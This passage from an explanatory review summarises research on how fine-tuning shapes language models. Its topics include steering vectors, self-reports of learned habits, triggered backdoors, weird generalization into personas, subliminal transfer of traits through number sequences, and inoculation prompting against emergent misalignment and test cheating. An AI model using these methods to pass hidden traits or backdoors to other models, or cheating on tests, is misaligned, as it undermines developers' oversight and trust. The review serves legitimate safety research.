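In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Evans and colleagues applied the same idea to facts about the model itself. They trained models to choose between options such as a small guaranteed reward and an even chance of a large one. The models learned to take the risky option every time, although no example labelled it as risky. When asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, one of these models answered "Risk-seeking" (Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). Models trained on insecure code made statements such as "The code I write is insecure" (*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, 2026).

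Betley and colleagues use the term "behavioural self-awareness" for a model's ability to describe a learned behaviour without being trained to describe it. The models' answers alone don't show how they do this. Training might store a description of the habit in the model. The model might simulate a choice and report the outcome. Or training might change something that affects both choices and self-descriptions, without the model detecting anything about itself.

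### One vector in place of an adapter

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), a different group from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found evidence for the shift in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated the risk, city and function experiments on the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, using rank-64 LoRA on a single layer. At each token, the trained adapter adds a vector to that layer's output. They recorded this vector for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, then computed the cosine for every pair of these 40 vectors. At rank 64 the vectors could have pointed in many different directions, but nearly all the cosines were close to 1 in absolute value.

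This shows only that the adapter pushes along a single line, possibly by different amounts at different tokens. To test whether a constant push is enough, Wang, Engels and colleagues averaged the adapter's vectors into one, removed the adapter and added the average to the model. For the function $3x + 2$, the model could still describe the function, although less reliably than with the adapter. They then trained a single vector from scratch on the same examples, without LoRA. In all three tasks, this vector did at least as well as the adapter.

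Part of the explanation is that a constant vector can't store a separate rule for each scenario. If the training examples have little in common except that the chosen option is riskier, almost the only constant vector that makes all those choices more likely is one that pushes the model towards risk. That vector is still added when someone asks the model whether it prefers risk or safety. For the cities, the vector is added only where the codename appears. A vector that makes later layers treat "City 50337" like Paris would improve the predicted distances and also the answers about food.

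Wang, Engels and colleagues therefore propose that the original model already represents the concept and uses it for many purposes, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. When researchers fine-tuned snapshots of a model from different points in pretraining, the ability to name the hidden city or function appeared and disappeared from one snapshot to the next. The paper conjectures that this happens because the underlying representations break and recover during pretraining.

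### What doesn't fit

In the function task, five runs with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. If fine-tuning found an existing representation, the runs should have found the same one. The vectors were also very different from the obvious candidate, which is the average activation on the function's real name minus the average activation on its codename. Adding that candidate vector still worked well in early layers, so at least two quite different vectors can produce the same result.

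Part of the explanation could be that much of each vector does nothing. Suppose the vector from run $k$ is $v_k = c + u_k$, where $c$ is the part that matters and $u_k$ is an accident of that run, perpendicular to $c$ and to the accidents of other runs. Then

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}$$

If the accidental part is three times as long as the useful part, the cosine is only 0.1, even though both vectors contain the same $c$. Such accidental parts are likely here because each vector started as a random vector of length 1 and was trained without weight decay, which is commonly used to shrink components that don't help reduce the loss.

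But the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which $c$ is the obvious vector, still fails. If it were true, each learned vector would have a cosine of about 0.32 with the obvious vector for its own function, and usually a lower cosine with those for other functions. Wang, Engels and colleagues found no such difference. The different vectors may still lead to the same representation a few layers later. Comparing the activations there would test this.

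The result also depends on which layers are trained. When the researchers applied LoRA to all layers, as most people do, Gemma learned the city and function tasks but could hardly say anything about the hidden city or function. They suspect overfitting. The constant vector therefore explains out-of-context reasoning in a version of the experiment where they had to restrict LoRA to one layer to get the effect.

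The remaining problem is the backdoor task from *Tell Me About Yourself*. It trains a model to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, then tests whether the model can report that it has a trigger. Gemma learned the habit almost perfectly, but both the LoRA version and the trained vector did worse than the original model on questions about it. Since LoRA also failed, the task doesn't show whether a vector could be enough for a model to report its trigger.

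Oddly, the same vector, added to every prompt, made the model risky only after the trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues think attention explains this. Each token has a query, a vector that determines which earlier tokens it takes information from. The added vector may change the last token's query so that it picks up information from the trigger when the trigger is present. When they restored the original model's queries in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

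### Self-description with a rank-1 adapter

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small the change can be. They trained a rank-1 adapter on one layer for each of the three habits from *Tell Me About Yourself*. Two of these are taking risks and writing insecure code. The third is a game in which the model has to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. The researchers then asked questions such as "Is the code you write vulnerable?" and counted how often the answer matched the habit:

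| Habit | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | Main direction of the rank-1 change | Vector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring" (Gemma 2 27B) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring" (Gemma 2 27B) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

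The rank-1 column shows the best layer for each habit, which slightly inflates its scores. The tables also give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of each score comes from the fine-tuning.

For an input $x$, a rank-1 adapter adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$, where $a$ is the single row of LoRA's matrix $A$ and $b$ is the single column of $B$. The input changes only how much of $b$ is added, which makes it less surprising that a single vector can replace the adapter. The informative results are that rank 1 was enough, and that a fixed amount works nearly as well as one that varies from token to token.

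Bozoukov and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B separately on risky choices and on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities between the two sets ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. The risk vectors still scored at least 0.92 after the researchers removed the insecure-code directions from them. Risk vectors produced the right answer to questions about code only 18–22% of the time, and code vectors produced the right answer to questions about risk only 10–11% of the time.

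They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain and not one general ability. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that fine-tuning does not work by strengthening a shared direction for self-awareness. Vectors for risk and bad code should be nearly perpendicular simply because risk and bad code are different things. If the model has a general ability to answer questions about itself, that ability may be in the weights that fine-tuning did not change and serve both domains equally well.

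### Self-knowledge or a side effect?

These results suggest a deflationary argument about what the models are doing:

1. One vector changes both what the model chooses and how it describes itself.
2. The vector represents risk, and not the fact that the model takes risks.
3. A self-description that comes straight from such a vector is a side effect of training and not self-knowledge.

There is good evidence that one vector changes both choices and self-descriptions about risk. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained their vector only on choices and tested it on self-descriptions. But the two can differ, as they did in the backdoor task. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied seven such hidden habits in Qwen3-14B, including adding poisonous ingredients to recipes, but only those for fish. They argue that there is no particular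 reason to expect a habit's direction to affect the model's answers about itself, because training has given the model stock answers about being helpful and harmless.

They then trained a small adapter that keeps the habit's direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. With this adapter, the models reported all seven habits at least some of the time, but with a random direction they reported none. This suggests that a model describes a habit when its direction is active during the answer, and that triggered habits go unreported because the question doesn't activate their directions. But an active direction may not be enough, since plain steering didn't have the same effect on the one dataset they tried.

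It is harder to establish whether the vector represents only risk. Wang, Engels and colleagues looked at which tokens the vectors make more likely. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering", "clarinet" and words for "reduce" in several languages. None of them relates to the model itself. However, the method can easily miss things, since it found nothing readable in the vector for Tokyo.

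Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how a model could give a correct report without any self-knowledge. Suppose someone stimulates the neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as most answers to that question would, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". In the same way, a vector that makes the word "risk" more likely could lead a model to answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

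Some of the questions that Bozoukov and colleagues asked rule out the crude explanation that the model is merely biased towards certain words. A bias towards words about insecurity doesn't obviously make a model answer "yes" when asked whether its code is vulnerable, or give a low number when asked to rate its code's security. But a model that has become inclined to call any code vulnerable would give the same answers. Asking the model about others would test for this kind of general tendency. If the risk vector also makes the model describe a cautious pensioner or a typical AI assistant as risk-seeking, its answers are not about itself in particular.

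Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used this kind of control on twelve models without special fine-tuning. They asked each model how often it would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared its predictions with its behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). With the exact test questions the correlation was 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seemed to have a rough idea of how AI assistants behave and no special knowledge of themselves. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had acted before the training.

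Lindsey summarises another result, in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. A simple bias towards risk can't easily explain this, because the model had to get several arbitrary numbers right. It could have stored the numbers in training, without needing to observe itself as it decides, but stored knowledge about one's own habits is arguably still self-knowledge.

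### Is being caused by the habit enough?

A self-description may count as self-knowledge even if a vector for risk produces it directly. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. They apply this to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model that had written a poem about elephants claimed to have read it aloud several times. It can't have done this, so the report most likely imitates how human writers talk. In the second, a model correctly inferred from its consistent, focused answers that its sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) was low. This report qualifies as introspective because a different temperature would have led to different answers and so to a different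 report.

The risk-seeking model also qualifies, because its description is true and changes when someone adds or removes the vector behind the habit. Comșa and Shanahan point out that humans may be no different in kind, since on some accounts people also learn about their own minds the same way they understand others.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find this definition too weak. They require the process to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's report about its temperature would fail this test if another model could make the same judgement by reading the answers, and in their experiments models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. The risk-seeking model probably fails too, because an outsider can test whether it takes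 risks by offering it one lottery, which takes about as much computation as asking it. Self-reports would be more valuable for habits that nobody has thought to test, because finding those another way would mean trying thousands of scenarios.

Researchers can train models to describe such habits, but not yet reliably. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single LoRA adapter on many models with known habits, so that each model describes its own, and then applies the adapter to new models. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this method on their seven habits, the models reported some every time and others never. In the failed cases, the models confidently described habits they didn't have.

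For a model's self-report to count as introspection, Lindsey requires that it be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, not rely on reading the model's own earlier output, and come from an internal representation of the state *as* a state of the model. The last requirement excludes the "love" example. Lindsey reads the steering-vector result of Wang, Engels and colleagues as evidence that models know their habits partly through an introspective mechanism. But the result supports only the first three requirements, because a vector that pushes every answer towards risk could produce the same self-description without the model representing "I take risks" at all.

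Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. To establish introspection, they want evidence of a separate process that represents those states, which accurate reports alone can't provide.

Researchers have mostly looked for such a process with a different experiment, in which they inject a concept into the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that models process information about the injected state before they answer. Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported an injection when the prompt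 was unusual but nothing had been injected, so the models may have detected only that something was odd.

It isn't clear that the results of the injection experiments carry over to trained habits. In those experiments, the models are better at noticing that something has changed than at saying what changed. A risk-seeking model, by contrast, can say what its habit is, but there is no evidence that it has noticed a change.

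### Bird names and false self-descriptions

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow and seemingly harmless subject can change the identity or setting a model appears to adopt, which they call weird generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless traits of Hitler without mentioning him, and it took on his persona.

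These cases are a problem for the view that a causal link makes a self-description count as self-knowledge. As with the risky choices, training moves the model towards a concept that its examples share, and the model then describes itself accordingly, but here the description is false. A model trained on risky choices may be right about itself only because the concept behind its choices happens to describe it correctly. One could reply that "I live in the 19th century" is wrong about the date but accurate about the model's behaviour, since it is a fair guide to what the model will say next.

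GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so Betley and colleagues used an open one for their internal analysis. According to *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a sparse autoencoder showed that, in one of their settings, fine-tuning had strengthened broad persona features, which were active even on unrelated inputs, rather than features specific to the training task. This would be expected if fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector everywhere. Kutsyk and Zieliński found something similar after fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on another of the datasets, about German cities. The fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary prompts already carried the signal they were looking for, so they had to use the original model as their baseline.

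Neither observation shows that the features cause the odd behaviour, since a feature can shift a lot without affecting behaviour, as in Vetter and colleagues' models. The analysis also covers only one of six datasets, and uses a different model from the one that behaved as if it were in the 19th century.

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, gives better evidence that the personas exist before any fine-tuning. The researchers put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B and left its weights unchanged. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. By contrast, GPT-3.5 couldn't name a city from 200 distances in its prompt, perhaps because distances identify a city much less directly than a few biographical details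 identify a person.

If fine-tuning mostly adds a vector for whatever the examples have in common, researchers should be able to estimate that vector before training and predict the side effects. Until recently, too few cases were known to test this or any rival theory properly. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search with a small Qwen model to generate 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers who read the data picked a behaviour it would cause 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% from the text alone, so a prediction based on activations would have to beat that to show that looking inside the model helps.

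## How can meaningless numbers pass on a model's preferences?

People can't always tell from reading training data what a model will learn from it. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, without that instruction, on the numbers alone. The second copy began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers call this subliminal learning. It can also pass on misaligned behaviour.

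### Numbers from an owl lover

A teacher model writes the numbers, and a student model trains on them. The teacher's system prompt usually contains a few sentences such as "You love owls." The researchers typically give the teacher five numbers and ask for up to ten more. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest, often about 10,000 examples. They then ask the student in 50 different ways what its favourite animal is.

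*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's API. In the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that when Cloud and colleagues searched the numbers for signs of the trait, neither a language model acting as judge nor a model with the examples in its prompt could identify it. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect.

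The student also has to start from the same model as the teacher, or the effect mostly disappears. Blank and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-7B, which named cats as its favourite animal 2% of the time before training and 68% after training on numbers from a cat-loving copy of itself. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, training on the same numbers changed the rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. If the numbers contained a coded reference to cats, at least the larger of these models should have learned the preference too.

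### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

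$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about. A student that copies the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move a little towards whatever else the teacher has learned. The argument depends on both models having the same $J$, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that a shared starting point guarantees this. With different starting points, the formula would contain two different matrices, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

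The guarantee covers only a step taken near the shared starting point (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026), but real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens later in training, using a small network from Cloud and colleagues' work. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

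At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for copying the spare outputs with the gradient for recognising digits. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part at every step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its digit recognition fell to 10%. In this network, the tiny but persistent overlap transfers the ability.

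The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl result, though, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so $\delta$ is zero. Something else has to explain how the prompt's effect gets into the student's weights.

### Entangled and divergent tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are entangled with some animals. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's vector. These vectors overlap, as feature directions do in superposition, so raising the score of "owl" can also raise the score of "087". On this account, a teacher that prefers owls writes "087" slightly more often, and the student learns to make "087" more likely, which makes "owl" more likely too. Zur and colleagues supported this by showing that putting "087" in a model's prompt can make it favour owls.

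Schrodi and colleagues then trained students only on tokens that were not entangled, and the preference still transferred. This refuted the claim that subliminal learning needs entangled tokens, though entanglement could still exist and sometimes contribute. Blank and colleagues also found that their cat-loving students never answer "cat" when asked for their least favourite animal, even though a general boost to the word should show up there too.

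Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the signal comes from a small fraction of the tokens, which they call divergence tokens. At most positions in a sequence, teachers with different favourite animals would write the same next digit. At a few positions, several digits are about equally plausible and the system prompt decides between them, so a teacher prompted to love owls might write 4 where one prompted to love cats would write 7. When the researchers left these tokens out of the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

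That is good evidence of where the signal is in the data, but it doesn't explain how a student that learns to write 4 instead of 7 ends up preferring owls, or why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't.

### The system prompt as a vector

Blank and colleagues proposed that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers installs a similar vector in the student. They call this steering vector distillation. To test it, they defined two vectors:

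$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h_{\text{tuned}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are system prompts with and without the trait. The first vector is the average effect of the trait prompt on the original model. The second is the student's drift under the neutral prompt.

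The cosine between each student's vector and its teacher's rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait, well above the baseline from students of a neutral teacher. Some of the similarity might arise because both vectors are computed on number requests. But after Blank and colleagues subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was nearly perpendicular to most of the others.

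They then tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B:

| Vector | Is it sufficient? | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Steering the original model with it, in place of the system prompt, produced numbers that passed on the trait | Removing it from the teacher, with the system prompt still in place, produced numbers that passed on almost nothing |
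| Student's | Adding it to the original model made the trait much more common | Restoring the original model's component along it removed over half of the effect |

The teacher's vector also makes the numbers easier to predict. Adding it to the original model closed about 32% of the gap in loss between having no system prompt and having the cat-loving one. This connects the vector to what training rewards, as OpenAI's evidence did for its toxic persona feature.

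The results also held for students that learned from code or from paraphrased text, and for a teacher whose preference for cats came from fine-tuning. In that last case, the student's vector reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing the vector eliminated over 80% of it.

The tests on the student's vector are the weaker ones. In Qwen, up to half of the trait remained after the restoration, and steering didn't bring the preference up to the student's level. The steering was also stronger than the measured shift in some ways. Blank and colleagues took the vector from layer 10 and added it to every layer at 0.6 times its size, so the additions accumulated. In the code experiment, they added it at only one layer, but at seven times its size. They don't claim to have explained the effect exhaustively.

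### Which traits transfer, and between which models

The vector account, unlike the token accounts, predicts that a model won't learn a preference from numbers if adding the trait's vector directly (steering) can't change that preference. Blank and colleagues tested this for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The more often steering made the original model name an animal, the more often the trained student named it (rank correlation 0.75). Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering worked for peacocks, but the preference didn't transfer after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it had appeared at about the rate that steering predicted.

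A student can learn the vector without any visible change in preference. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, and the students' activations still moved in the matching direction. Whether a trait appears depends on whether the vector has a meaning within the model.

This also suggests why the effect fails between different models. Adding a vector for cats to a model makes it talk more about cats, but also has accidental effects, such as changing which digits it chooses. Filtering removes the recognisable references to cats from the data and leaves the accidental effects. Another copy of the same model can reproduce those digits by learning the cat vector, because the vector has the same accidental effects in both copies. In a different model, the cat vector favours other digits, so learning it doesn't help the model reproduce the ones in the data.

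Blank and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Steering a model with its own trait vectors made it better at predicting number sequences from a teacher that was a copy of it with the same trait. But steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's sequences. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't transfer between the two models in either direction.

### Why plain gradient descent struggles

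Developers usually train language models with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students trained with SGD fitted the numbers about as well as those trained with Adam but did not acquire the preference.

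They traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights with very large gradients. Suppose one weight's gradient swings between −100 and 100, while another's is always 1. With SGD, the step size has to be small enough to keep the first weight stable, so the second hardly moves. With Adam, both take steps of similar size, and the second weight's steps add up because they all go in the same direction. The gradient on the teacher's numbers has a small, consistent component along the teacher's vector, which acts like the second weight's gradient. Freezing the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and training the rest with a single shared step size was enough to fix the failure.

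But SGD does not block the effect altogether. Nief and colleagues got SGD to work about as well as Adam. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that in runs of 4,500 steps, SGD transferred the preference when the student saw 100,000 different examples, but not when it saw the same 10,000 thirty times. Adam transferred it even with the repeated 10,000. These results are consistent with Blank and colleagues' explanation if it describes why SGD is less efficient, not why SGD must fail.

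### Is it only a LoRA effect?

The main limitation of Blank and colleagues' result is that it depends on the training method. The preference transferred under LoRA, but full fine-tuning on the same kind of data didn't raise it above its original level in any of three open models. Nief and colleagues found the same and called the phenomenon an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at medium LoRA ranks and weak at very low and very high ones.

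Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. Low ranks need higher learning rates, and when the researchers tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks worked best. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned students. Full fine-tuning can therefore produce the effect without LoRA, but it needs far more data.

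Their explanation is that a student can fit a small dataset in many ways, including by memorising it. Memorising gets harder with each new example, while a general shift towards cats fits any amount of data equally well. LoRA and penalties on large weight changes also make memorising harder. With such penalties, rank-256 students acquired the preference from 10,000 examples, which they barely did otherwise. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples was much less effective than adding new ones.

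This resembles the idea that LoRA favours the persona shortcut in emergent misalignment, and it has a similar gap. Feng and colleagues found that many students that acquired a preference had weight changes concentrated in a few directions, but full fine-tuning on large datasets did not seem to produce such changes. It is still unclear whether a single vector is responsible in that case.

It also makes the original finding harder to interpret, because OpenAI does not disclose how its API trains models. The reliable results in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could be due to LoRA, the models themselves or something else. None of the studies of the mechanism looked inside those models.

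### When the teacher really is steered

If a system prompt works like a vector, adding an actual vector should have a more consistent effect. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that makes the teacher produce a chosen phrase, then added it to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers. In four open models, this transferred animal preferences far more reliably than a system prompt did. The method worked with SGD, and with full fine-tuning on only 10,000 examples.

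The student's activations also shifted along the vector used to steer the teacher, mostly at the layers where the researchers had applied it. When they steered other layers, the shift moved. Subtracting the vector from the teacher generally pushed the student in the opposite direction.

Whole sentences transferred too, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". The students rarely said them, but the numbers contained more information than the students' answers showed. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the original model and trained a single vector to predict the numbers. This vector closely matched the teacher's, and adding it at high strength made the model repeat the sentence.

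They could not recover a vector from a *prompted* teacher's numbers. Hadley and Gultepe had the same problem with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A single vector trained on a steered teacher's numbers transferred the preference better than LoRA did, but one trained on a prompted teacher's numbers didn't transfer it reliably. Hadley and Gultepe also compared each student's shift with a vector for its animal. Students of steered teachers matched the vector closely at the layer where the teacher had been steered, while students of prompted teachers hardly matched it at any layer. They conclude that a student of a prompted teacher does not imitate a steering vector.

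That conflicts with Blank and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests like "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the effect of the cat-loving prompt on requests for numbers. A student could easily match the second vector without matching the first. The failure to train a vector is a stronger objection, but Hadley and Gultepe let that vector act at only one layer, and a system prompt changes the activations at every layer. Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector at every layer when they showed that it makes the numbers more predictable. Training a separate vector for each layer on a prompted teacher's numbers would be a fairer test.

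Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, provide some evidence that an average shift in the student's activations might carry the preference. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images, on numbers generated by teacher models that had been prompted to have a preference. They then averaged the change in the student's activations at each layer and added the averages to the original model's activations. When an image generator used the altered model to read its prompts, it drew cats 7.2 percentage points more often than with the original model. With the trained students, the increase was 5.3 points.

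But the shift matters more at some tokens than at others, which a description using one average vector leaves out. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with its default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". A student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time with this prompt, but only 13% with an empty one. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. Apparently the student learns to add the signal at tokens it saw throughout training, and attention carries it to the answer.

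Hadley and Gultepe explain the link between animals and numbers as essentially noise in the weights. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This fits Blank and colleagues' account quite well, since noise should add accidental effects on digits, and only the shared starting point makes those effects readable. The noise result comes from a single version of the experiment, and results for the same model also vary between groups. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time, but Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

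### From emerald to green

If the link were pure noise, a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions would have no reason to produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested how preferences spread between related traits. For each teacher trait $z$ and possible answer $z'$, they measured how much training raised the log probability of the answer, averaged over ten questions $q$:

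$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{orig}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

A teacher model that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 56% of the cases, an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of the same colour or a similar animal. These groups appeared in all the models compared, and also when the teacher wrote random tokens or chemical symbols instead of numbers.

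Related traits also changed the teacher's choice of numbers in similar ways, so the strongest version of the noise account is wrong. The numbers may be arbitrary, but similar prompts tend to produce similar numbers, as one would expect if the prompts shift the activations in similar directions.

Zhao and Zhong also compared the token and vector accounts in twelve settings with Qwen2.5. They added the vector for each teacher's prompt to the original model and recorded which answers became more likely. These changes correlated with the transfer they observed, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.81. The correlations for two measures based on entangled tokens never exceeded 0.44 and were mostly close to zero.

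The numbers also seem to pass on the topic more than the attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

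If the student has mostly learned a concept, someone with access to its weights might be able to identify it. Amjith and colleagues tried this without the training data. They scored 12,688 English words by how strongly the student's LoRA weights write along the original model's direction for each word. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. For five of the other six students, the trait was "cat" and the top word was "kitten".

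## Why does asking for a bad trait during training keep a model from learning it?

If people can't always tell what training data will teach a model, they can't reliably remove the harmful part. Inoculation prompting leaves the data in place and adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training. When the prompt is removed after training, the model shows much less of the trait. Two groups published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to cheat to the training prompts to keep a model from learning to cheat on coding tests. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mainly with GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API.

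### Capitals without Spanish

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and showed them in unrelated conversations. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Neither combination appeared in the training data. The separation was imperfect because the Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well.

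Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had also made the model misaligned without the prompt. Models trained with the prompt still learned the narrow habits in the data, including writing insecure code.

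Inoculation also worked on subliminal learning. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time, and 25% of the time after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved owls. Prompts that mentioned owls, even one that told the model to hate them, prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. This fits the later finding by Amjith and colleagues that such numbers pass on a topic more than an attitude to it.

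The wording of the prompt matters a lot. When the training data was insecure code, a prompt about code with subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. "You are malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

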